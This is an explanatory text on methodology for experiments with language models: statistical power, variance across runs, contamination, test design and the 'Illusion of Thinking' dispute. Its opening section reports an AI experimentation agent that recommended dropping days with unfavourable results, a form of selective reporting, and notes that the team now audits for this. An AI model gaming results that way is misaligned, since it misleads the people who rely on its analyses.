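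Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, conclude that agents produce plausible findings faster than anyone can check them. They asked one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none in the same health survey, and both succeeded. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The first agent found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for each additional 10 units of vitamin D. The second reported no association, but its range of uncertainty, from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06, includes the first agent's estimate.

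Agents also behave this way outside such demonstrations. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product on groups of users. In a number of sessions, it recommended dropping the days with unfavourable results. The team now audits completed sessions for requests and suggestions to do this.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. It examined the code and raw model calls of agents that had produced two research papers, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead. But this is only two papers, and some collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early.

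Fa and Culjak want agents to use their cheap labour to try to refute claims, and want every result to come with the best such attempt. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value. Agents run many reasonable analyses of the same data and record all of them, and the m-value is the share whose result is at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value means that few reasonable analyses would have given so extreme a result. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if analyses were chosen unselectively. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents try, so it can be used to flag selective reporting but not to identify the correct analysis.

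The immigration and vitamin D studies used existing surveys, so running another analysis was much easier than collecting more data. Someone studying a language model can usually get more data. After an agent has searched through hundreds of analyses, the researcher can choose one, make no further changes to it, write down what it predicts, and run it once on items that neither of them has seen.

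## Choosing models, training runs and the number of test items

After writing a hypothesis, a researcher has to choose a model and decide how many of its training runs to test and how many test items to use. These choices limit which claims the results can support. For example, someone who asks one commercial chatbot 100 questions may learn something about that chatbot that week, but very little about how similar language models work.

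### What closed models can and cannot support

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls a model closed if researchers can only send it text and read its replies, as with ChatGPT in a browser. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights and the code needed to run it. The paper finds three problems with using closed models in research.

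Providers change models without changing their names, so a result from March may no longer hold in June. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Providers also withdraw old models. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are gone, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. Vaccaro advises recording the version and the date, which lets readers see when two results may concern different systems.

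Another problem is that a closed model is usually a product with other parts besides the language model. These may include hidden instructions from the provider, a web search, a calculator, filters that block some replies, and an undisclosed rule for picking tokens. If the product does arithmetic well, researchers cannot tell whether the language model or the calculator did the arithmetic.

Such additions can change the results. Schick and colleagues (2023), cited by Michaelov and colleagues, found that a language model did better at arithmetic when it had access to a calculator. The software that runs a test can also affect the results. In an invented example, a closed model plays a set of puzzle games through a harness, a program that passes each situation to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. The model scores 60% with the testers' standard harness and 95% with its developer's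 harness, which helps the model keep track of a long session.

The score of 95% shows that a system built on this model can solve nearly the whole test, but not that the model would do as well in a different harness. The 35-point gap depends on the model as well as the harness, since a weaker model might gain little from the same harness. With most closed products, researchers see only one configuration and cannot make even this comparison.

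The remaining problem is that closed models return text but no internal states, and usually not the probabilities behind the text. Michaelov and colleagues describe a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater instead. To test whether a model's predictions reflect what is physically possible, researchers can compare the probabilities of "leaves" as the filling, which would be odd but possible, and "water", which would not work. The model's most likely continuation may be neither word, so its reply alone doesn't show which of the two is more probable. Asking the model which word makes sense is a different task, because it also requires skill at answering questions.

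Their verdict depends on the kind of claim.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a thing | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can verify, such as proofs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version is stable | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if the version is stable and the model can be separated from the product | Yes |
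| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; it may also take the training data or code |

A model's training data may include the test items. Researchers can check this only if the developers release the training data as well as the weights, as they did for the Pythia and OLMo models.

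Michaelov and colleagues conclude that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model. They argue that a closed model's reported lead should not be taken at face value, because the three problems affect that comparison too. This is their response to the objection that the most capable models are closed, so researchers who avoid them study weaker systems than the ones people use.

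This answers only part of the objection. The lead may be real even if its size is in doubt, and some behaviours may appear only in the strongest systems. A claim about a widely used product also has to be tested on that product. Michaelov and colleagues themselves accept closed models for studying how products affect their users and for showing that a harmful behaviour exists.

The objection does not help researchers study mechanisms, though, because they cannot access a closed model's activations, however capable it is. They can record a behaviour in a closed model and look for its mechanism in an open-weight model that behaves the same way on the same items. But it is a further hypothesis that the two models share a mechanism. In the experiment that removed nouns from entailment questions, for instance, Grok 4.7 did not follow the pattern of the models that answered directly, so we might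 learn little about Grok from a mechanism found in one of those models.

### Why one training run is not enough for a claim about a recipe

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model gets one checkpoint. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about a single checkpoint from claims about the procedure that produced it. In a hypothetical example, a researcher measures a gender bias of 0.35 in one BERT model, and a treatment lowers it to 0.25. The researcher then trains a new BERT with the treatment applied from the beginning and measures 0.30. The treatment may work less well when applied from the beginning, or the new model may have been more biased than the first without it. The researcher can't tell which from one run of each kind.

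To let researchers answer such questions, Sellam and colleagues trained BERT from scratch 25 times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The 100 BERTs described earlier all started from the same pre-trained model, so comparing them could not reveal variation from pre-training.

One of their tests was coreference, or deciding whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score was the correlation, across 60 occupations, between how strongly a model linked an occupation with one gender and the real proportions of men and women in that job. Accuracy hardly varied between runs (62.6% ± 1.2), but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher with only one of these models could have reported that BERT was nearly free of this bias or strongly biased, depending on the model.

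Sellam and colleagues then trained each of the 25 models a little further on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped. Scores afterwards ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, overlapping the earlier range. A researcher who compared one original model with a retrained version of another could have found a large benefit or none. Comparing each retrained model with its own original removed most of this noise. The average score fell from 0.42 to 0.26.

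*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found more stability in newer models. It studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of text-generating models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, except for two of the ten runs at the largest size, whose loss suddenly spiked during training and whose accuracy dropped. A researcher who trained only one model of that size would have had a one in five chance of getting such a run.

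Individual answers varied more than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If a question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on only 62.5% of questions. These are small models that get many questions wrong, and stronger models may agree more often. Still, an explanation of why a model missed one particular question may apply to a single run.

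The two studies also differ on why bias scores vary between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues saw large variation on their gender-bias tests but thought it reflected small or badly made tests more than real differences between models. Sellam and colleagues, who repeated the last stage of training five times for each BERT model, attributed a large part of the variation to pre-training. Both could be right, since the tests differed. A researcher needs repeated measurements of each run to tell whether the variation comes from the models or from the way they were measured.

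Repeating pre-training takes a lot of computing. Pre-training each of the 25 BERTs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and BERT is much smaller than current models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a group that trained a 7-billion-weight model ten times, but the group had not released the checkpoints. Most researchers therefore have to use the public sets of small models, repeat only the fine-tuning, or limit their claims to the checkpoint they tested.

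Even many runs of one recipe do not support a general claim about a method, such as "this training objective makes models better at grammar". Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, compares the usual practice to giving a drug to one patient, giving nothing to a very different patient, and crediting the drug with the difference. To support the general claim, she would define a population of systems that differ in their other methods and data, and draw a random sample from it. She would then run each sampled system once with the method and once without it, and use the average difference to estimate the method's effect. She describes this as the procedure for a world rich in resources. Researchers without the resources for this can still vary two or three other features of the recipe and check whether the effect remains.

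### Margins of error with related items and few runs

In this invented example, a researcher tests one checkpoint on 1,000 items. She made them by writing 200 templates, such as "The [person] visited the [person]", and filling each with five sets of words. The model gets 80% right.

If the items were independent, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of items to another, would be

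$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000}} \approx 0.0126.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points. If she repeated the experiment many times with new items, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the model's true accuracy on items of this kind.

But her items are not independent. A model that fails one sentence built from a template will often fail the other four, so the four tell her less than four unrelated items would. Suppose the correlation between results within a template is 0.3. In the variance of the total score, each item contributes its own variance and also a share of 0.3 for each of the four related items. The variance is therefore larger by a factor of

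$$1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.3 = 2.2.$$

The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, about 1.48, so the interval widens from ±2.5 to about ±3.7 points. Her 1,000 items give as much precision as about 1,000 / 2.2 ≈ 455 independent ones.

Writing more sentences for the same templates would narrow the interval very little. Even with unlimited sentences for each of the 200 templates, it would shrink only to about ±3.0 points. With 400 templates and five sentences for each, it would shrink to ±2.6. The loss of precision is extreme in sets with few templates. HANS has 30,000 pairs from 30 templates, so with a correlation of 0.3 within templates, it would give only about as much precision as 100 independent pairs.

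Related items are also common in tests that aren't built from templates, such as several questions about the same passage or one mathematics problem in many languages. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) proposes using earlier results to plan how precise an evaluation will be, taking into account the number of sources as well as the number of problems. In the invented example, the researcher could estimate the correlation from a pilot.

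The interval of ±3.7 points still concerns one checkpoint. To make a claim about the recipe, the researcher trains it twice more and tests all three runs on the same items. They score 74%, 80% and 86%, so the mean is again 80%. The runs differ from the mean by −6, 0 and +6 points, and their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{36 + 0 + 36}{3 - 1}} = 6.$$

The standard error of the mean is $6/\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$ points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so she has to multiply the standard error by 4.30, the value from Student's t distribution for three observations, instead of 1.96. The margin of error is $4.30 \times 3.46 \approx 15$ points. Her best estimate for the recipe is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 95%.

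More test items would hardly narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow it to about ±4.3 points. Ulmer and colleagues suggest adapting the number of runs to the variation observed, and a preregistered plan can include a rule for doing so.

The interval of ±15 points leaves out the uncertainty from her choice of items, which are also a sample of those she could have written. Sellam and colleagues devised the Multi-Bootstrap to account for variation in both runs and items. A program draws runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, and draws items the same way. It computes the average score, then repeats the whole procedure, in their case 1,000 times. The spread of these averages measures the uncertainty in the original estimate.

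They used it to test whether training BERT on the swapped pronouns from the beginning reduced bias more than adding them at the end. The average bias score was 0.19 with the pronouns swapped from the beginning and 0.26 with them added at the end. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true difference were zero, was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.13 when they resampled both. If they had resampled only the runs, they would have reported strong evidence for a difference that might well have been due to chance.

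### When there are only a few items

The simple formula for the interval relies on a mathematical result called the central limit theorem (CLT), and is an approximation that improves as the number of items grows. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that the formula works for benchmarks with thousands of items but usually gives intervals that are far too narrow for small, specialised ones. The paper recommends other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

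For example, if a model gets all 20 items right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%.

Some popular tests are small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends ways to measure and reduce the noise in evaluations, opens with an example of someone choosing between two models using three popular tests. One of these, the programming test HumanEval, has 164 problems. A score of 80% on it has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so a gap of two or three points between the models would be weak evidence that the higher-scoring one was better.

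### How many items it takes to find a difference

Most hypotheses about how models work predict a difference between two conditions, such as items with high and low word overlap. A statistical test can find a difference that does not exist or miss one that does. Its power is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for power of at least 80%. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which introduced a toolkit for comparing systems, noted that calculating power was normal in psychology and clinical trials but rare in NLP.

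Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in one condition and 75% in the other, and that the conditions use separate, independent items. To have 80% power with a 5% risk of a false positive, a researcher needs in each condition

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{(0.80 - 0.75)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

items. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small effects are expensive: telling 80% from 77.5% would take about 4,200 items in each condition. If the items came from templates like those in the earlier example, the 1,090 would grow by the factor of 2.2 to about 2,400.

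Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. In a paired design, each item appears in both conditions, for example with and without one changed word, or two models answer the same items. Items that are easy in both conditions, or hard in both, contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose 10% of items are right only in the first condition and 5% are right only in the second. The difference is still five points, but the term in brackets in the formula falls from 0.3475 to $0.15 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475$, and the researcher needs only about 460 items. If success in one condition were unrelated to success in the other, she would still need about 1,090 items, though one set would serve for both conditions.

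The usual test for paired results of this kind is McNemar's, which uses only the items where the two conditions differ. With 460 items, she would expect about 46 to be right only in the first condition and 23 only in the second:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(46 - 23)^2}{46 + 23} \approx 7.7.$$

This is well above 3.84, the threshold at the 5% level.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how many published comparisons had enough statistical power. They collected results on GLUE, then the standard set of language tests, and calculated the smallest gain over the best existing model that each test could reliably detect.

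| Test | Items | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power (points) | Average gain in papers that claimed a new best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| MNLI | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the gains researchers claimed were too small to detect reliably. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of all the comparisons had adequate power. The estimate relies on predictions of how often two models would agree, because most papers did not publish the models' individual answers. GLUE is no longer the standard, but the same calculation applies to any test of similar size.

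Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of all people prefer system B to system A. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, and a study of 25 about 30% of the time. In the smaller study, a result in favour of B is significant only if at least 18 people, or 72%, choose B, so every such result overstates the true 65%. If journals publish only the significant studies, readers will see an exaggerated effect even if every study was conducted honestly.

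For designs that no simple formula covers, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher writes a program that generates invented results with the expected effect, including any templates or repeated runs, and applies the planned test to them. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the estimated power is the share of repetitions that give a significant result in the right direction. The size of the effect is difficult to guess, so they suggest using pilot data or earlier studies and trying a range of values. They advise against calculating power after the experiment from the effect it found.

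### Effect sizes and results that are not significant

A p-value does not measure how large or important an effect is. In the invented results below, the smaller effect has the smaller p-value.

| Items in each condition | Accuracies (%) | Difference and 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80.5 and 80.0 | 0.5 ± 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 80 and 72 | 8 ± 8.3 | 0.06 |

The first experiment gives good evidence of a difference too small to explain much about the model. The second suggests a difference that could matter a great deal, but leaves its size almost unknown. Its p-value misses the usual threshold of 0.05, but would have met it if one more item had come out right in the better condition and one fewer in the other, even though the evidence would have barely changed. Ulmer and colleagues cite advice to report the size of an effect alongside its p-value, and a long-standing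 criticism of sorting results into "significant" and "not significant".

The interval in the second experiment runs from −0.3 to 16.3 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a very large one. They therefore do not show that the factor under test has no effect. Similarly, the p-value of 0.13 in the BERT experiment did not rule out that training from the beginning was better than adding the data at the end.

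Hypotheses about how models work often predict that a change will make no difference. For instance, if a model relies on matching words, reordering them should not change its answers. Testing such a prediction requires an experiment large enough to detect a meaningful effect. The researcher first decides how large an effect would matter, say two percentage points, and then collects enough items for the whole confidence interval to fall within two points of zero. At 80% accuracy, this takes nearly 3,100 independent items in each condition, even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

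### Testing many components at once

Studies of mechanisms usually test many parts of a model. Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which carry out the attention operation side by side. The version of BERT in most experiments has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. If a researcher switches off each head in turn and tests at the 5% level whether accuracy changes, she should expect

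$$144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$$

significant results even if no head matters. Seven heads with a plausible story about each would look like a discovery.

The Bonferroni correction, which Ulmer and colleagues describe as safe and conservative, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a head would count as significant only if its p-value were below $0.05/144 \approx 0.00035$. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. It also reduces power, so the researcher needs about two and a half times as many items to detect the same effect with 80% power.

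She can often accept a few false findings in a first search, as long as she retests the heads it finds. Suppose that 10 of the 144 heads matter and that each test has 80% power. At the 5% level, she would expect to find 8 of the 10, along with about 7 of the 134 that do nothing, so nearly half of her 15 findings would be false. If she retests those 15 on new items with a threshold of 0.05/15, each false one has only about a 0.3% chance of passing.

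Testing on new items protects her from a result that depends on which items she happened to choose, but the result could still be peculiar to this checkpoint. To claim that the training recipe produces heads of this kind, she would have to find them again in other training runs, where they may be in different layers.

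## Writing test items that separate rival explanations

A model's answers can test a hypothesis about how it works if rival explanations predict different answers to the same items. HANS tested whether models rely on word overlap by including sentence pairs on which the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Researchers have several standard ways of building such items, but a model can still pass or fail them for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis, and much of the work is finding and controlling for those reasons.

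### Minimal pairs and crossed factors

A minimal pair is two items that differ only in the feature under test. The best-known collection for language models is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of English sentences. In each pair one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Here is an invented pair of this kind:

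- The lawyers near the doctor are tired.
- The lawyers near the doctor is tired.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

$$P(s) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the probabilities of those earlier words cancel, and the comparison depends on the probability of the verb and of "tired" after it. Each word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so longer sentences usually get lower probabilities, and the two sentences should have the same length.

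If a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The lawyers near the doctor", this is evidence against its matching the verb to the nearest noun, because "doctor" would call for "is". But the model might simply find "are" more likely everywhere. A researcher can test for this by varying whether the subject and the nearer noun are singular or plural, which gives four openings: "The lawyer near the doctor", "The lawyer near the doctors", "The lawyers near the doctor" and "The lawyers near the doctors". A model that matches the verb to the subject gets all four right. One that matches it to the nearest noun gets only the first and last right, and one that always prefers "are" gets only the last two right. The last two models would both score 50%, so the researcher should report the results for each opening separately.

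Crossing also reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when the nouns agree in number, 96% when a plural subject precedes a singular noun, and 80% when a singular subject precedes a plural noun. A mismatched nearer noun then lowers accuracy mainly when it is plural, which neither simple rule predicts. People make agreement errors with a similar bias. A researcher who tested only plural subjects would find a two-point drop in accuracy and miss the 18-point drop for singular subjects.

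### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Researchers can also change a rule of a familiar task while keeping the reasoning the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). For example, 34 + 28 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where you carry at nine instead of ten. The procedure is still to add the columns and carry, so a model that has learned it in general should do about as well in base 9, while a model that has only learned sums in base 10 should do much worse.

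A wrong answer might also mean that the model ignored the words "base 9". So Wu and colleagues added control items, which are much easier than the task but still have different answers under the two rules. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, 38 is followed by 40, and a model that answers 39 is counting in base 10.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4 when the prompt told it to think step by step.

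| Task | Changed rule | Usual version (%) | Altered version (%) | Control items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out what a program prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Give objects' coordinates | Compass directions rotated by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
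| Find the main subject and verb | Object-verb-subject word order | 76.0 | 70.0 | 96.0 |

In the first row, GPT-4 lost about 60 points but missed only 10% of the control items, so misunderstanding the instruction explains little of the loss. The controls matter more for weaker models. An early version of Claude got 0.9% of the base-9 sums right and failed more than half of the control items, so its score is weaker evidence of whether it could add.

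The altered version may also be harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues concede that base-9 sums have more digits on average than base-10 sums, and that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. But GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%), which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%), even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than difficulty.

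When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and the gap to base 10 shrank from 60 points to about 12. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained, but most of the original gap closed without further training, so the first test had greatly understated what the model could do. They conclude that general and memorised procedures coexist in the same model, which fits both results.

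These models are from 2023 and long out of date. More recent tests of the same kind still found failures in the first generations of reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length in writing before they answer. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan and colleagues (2025) changed a phrase in primary-school problems and found large drops in performance for models such as DeepSeek-R1. This design especially needs control items, because a model might treat a small change to a well-known problem as a typo.

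### Items that a model has already seen

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. A model can then recall the answers, so a high score is weak evidence of how it solves problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The reasoning models' lead was larger on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one. Either the newer problems were harder and reasoning helped more, or fewer of them had leaked into the training data.

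People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the newer problems were not harder, yet the models did worse on them. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a possible sign of contamination. The evidence is weak because each exam has only 15 problems and different people took the two competitions. Still, comparing model scores with human scores is useful wherever people have taken both versions of a test.

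The surest remedy is to write items after the model's training ended and keep them private, or to generate new ones from rules. Researchers can also check for contamination directly, and Dhar and colleagues mention a method that compares the probability a model assigns to the published order of a test's items with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled orders. Because the order is arbitrary, a model that consistently assigns a higher probability to the published order has probably trained on that file. The method requires access to the model's probabilities.

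A model may still solve new items with a familiar procedure. For example, a model that has learned to add only in base 10 could answer a thousand new base-10 sums. Altered tasks address this, but Wu and colleagues warn that nobody can be certain how rare an alteration is in the training data.

### Prompt wording, answer format and task demands

Small changes in wording can change a result. When Wu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8 and rose from 23.4% to 38.6% in base 9, so the gap between the two bases shrank from 59 points to 22. Michaelov and colleagues add that the hidden instructions in chat products can distort comparisons between models for the same reason. A researcher with an open-weight model can write several wordings in advance, test every item with each one, and report how much the results vary.

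The answer format raises similar problems. A model may favour option A or say "yes" too readily. Researchers can control for this by making each option correct equally often and asking each question with the options in both orders. An answer can also fail because of its form. In one of Wu's tasks, models wrote programs that draw an object. When the object had to be upside down, the share of valid programs from GPT-3.5 fell from 99% to 62%. A program that does not run counts as a failure even if the model had worked out the correct drawing, so researchers should report invalid answers separately from wrong ones.

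A test may also demand skills unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*, tested the same abilities with more demanding methods, such as asking a model to produce an answer, and less demanding ones, such as comparing the probabilities it assigns to given answers. Models scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the difference was larger for smaller models and those with less training. An ability that seems to appear only in large models may therefore also be present in small ones that fail the test because of its other demands.

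The remedy is to test each ability in the least demanding way possible and add control items that make the same other demands but don't require the ability. Suppose a researcher asks a model to find the ungrammatical sentence in a list of ten and reply with its number. As a control, she can ask for the number of the sentence that contains the word "piano". If the model fails both, she has learned little about its grammar.

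### Stated judgements and probabilities

BLiMP compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. Researchers can also ask a chatbot which sentence is better English. Hu and Levy (2023) compared these approaches in *Prompting Is Not a Substitute for Probability Measurements in Large Language Models* and found that the models' stated judgements were generally less accurate than the probability comparisons and often disagreed with them. A wrong stated judgement is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the grammar.

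A model's stated confidence also may not match the probabilities it computes, because it cannot read those probabilities directly, even though it can write "90% certain". Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where doctors would want to know how probable the model's second and third choices were.

Probabilities can mislead too, because they also reflect how common a word is, and a model may split the probability of a correct answer between "doctor" and "physician". For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer before any reasoning may have little to do with the answer it would eventually reach. The right measure depends on the hypothesis. Probabilities are better for testing what a model has learned of English grammar, but the model's replies are better for testing a claim about what users will read.

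### What a fair comparison with people requires

Claiming that people find a task easy and a model does not means comparing two experiments, which should be as alike as possible. People and models need the same items and scoring, and equivalent instructions, examples and practice. Lampinen (2023), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, re-examined a comparison in which the people had been trained on the task but the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the larger models did as well as the people or better.

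Working time and aids matter too. Wu and colleagues hypothesize, but did not measure, that people might also do worse on altered tasks if they had to hurry, but would cope with ample time. A person adding in base 9 with a pencil is more like a model that writes out its working than one that must answer at once.

Whether a model reaches "human level" can also depend on which people it is compared with. Linguists did much better than crowd workers on HANS, so a model that scored between the two groups would reach human level only by the crowd workers' standard. Even if a model and a group of people both score 80%, they are probably solving the task in different ways if they miss different items.

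### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Several of these confounds came together in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, which a group at Apple published in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues wanted tasks whose difficulty they could raise gradually while keeping the rules the same, and chose four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
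- In Checker Jumping, rows of red and blue checkers swap places by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds fell to nearly zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was almost perfect on five disks but began to fail at around eight. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less working than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when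 the prompt included the algorithm for solving the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the study had marked models as failing at an impossible task. He also estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit in the allowed output. The Blocks World prompt had asked for the fewest moves, but the checking program accepted any valid solution, so the models may have been working on a harder problem than the one being scored. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks and reported very high accuracy, but he ran too few trials to support a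 firm conclusion.

Lawsen was right that some River Crossing items were impossible, and a simple search program could have found them before the experiment. But output length cannot explain the collapse at eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, where the solution has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models stop early to avoid long answers, and quoted model output to that effect. Stopping early would leave a correct but unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

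Asking for a program also changes the original task from carrying out the procedure to stating it. The result shows that models can state the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, but they may be able to recall it, since many textbooks print a program for the puzzle.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because most of their models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

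Two groups reran parts of the study in 2025. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi and asked for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answers was not the cause. But on solvable versions of River Crossing, it did well with a two-person boat, and with a four-person boat it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. It struggled only with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

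The number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard a river-crossing puzzle is. With a boat that holds four people, a hundred pairs can cross with almost no planning. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) found the collapse again with up to eight disks, even though no answer ran out of space. Su and colleagues then had two models play move by move, while a program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position each time. This should have helped if the difficulty lay in keeping track of the disks, but the models failed even earlier and often got stuck in loops. The result is suggestive, but Su and colleagues ran each test only once and tried this set-up only with the models' non-reasoning versions.

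### What survives of the collapse

The collapse itself is well supported for the models of 2025, at least on the Tower of Hanoi. It is much less clear that it shows an absence of general reasoning. One rival explanation is that a model knows the procedure and occasionally slips. If it makes each move correctly with probability $p$, and a single error spoils the solution, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

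A constant error rate of 1% per move is enough to make accuracy collapse suddenly as puzzles get larger. With $p = 0.99$, the model solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and fewer than 1% with nine.

This explanation fits some of the evidence. With its usual random sampling of tokens, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at nine disks. An accuracy of 99.33% per move would give 18% at eight disks and about 3% at nine, which is hard to tell from zero in 25 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues answered a version of this objection by switching off random sampling, and the collapse remained. But a model can still make mistakes without random sampling.

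More evidence comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, a puzzle that takes just over a million moves. Its system had the model choose one move at a time, corrected errors by a vote among repeated answers, and completed the whole sequence. We would expect this result if accumulated slips were the problem, but it does not show that the model could do the task alone.

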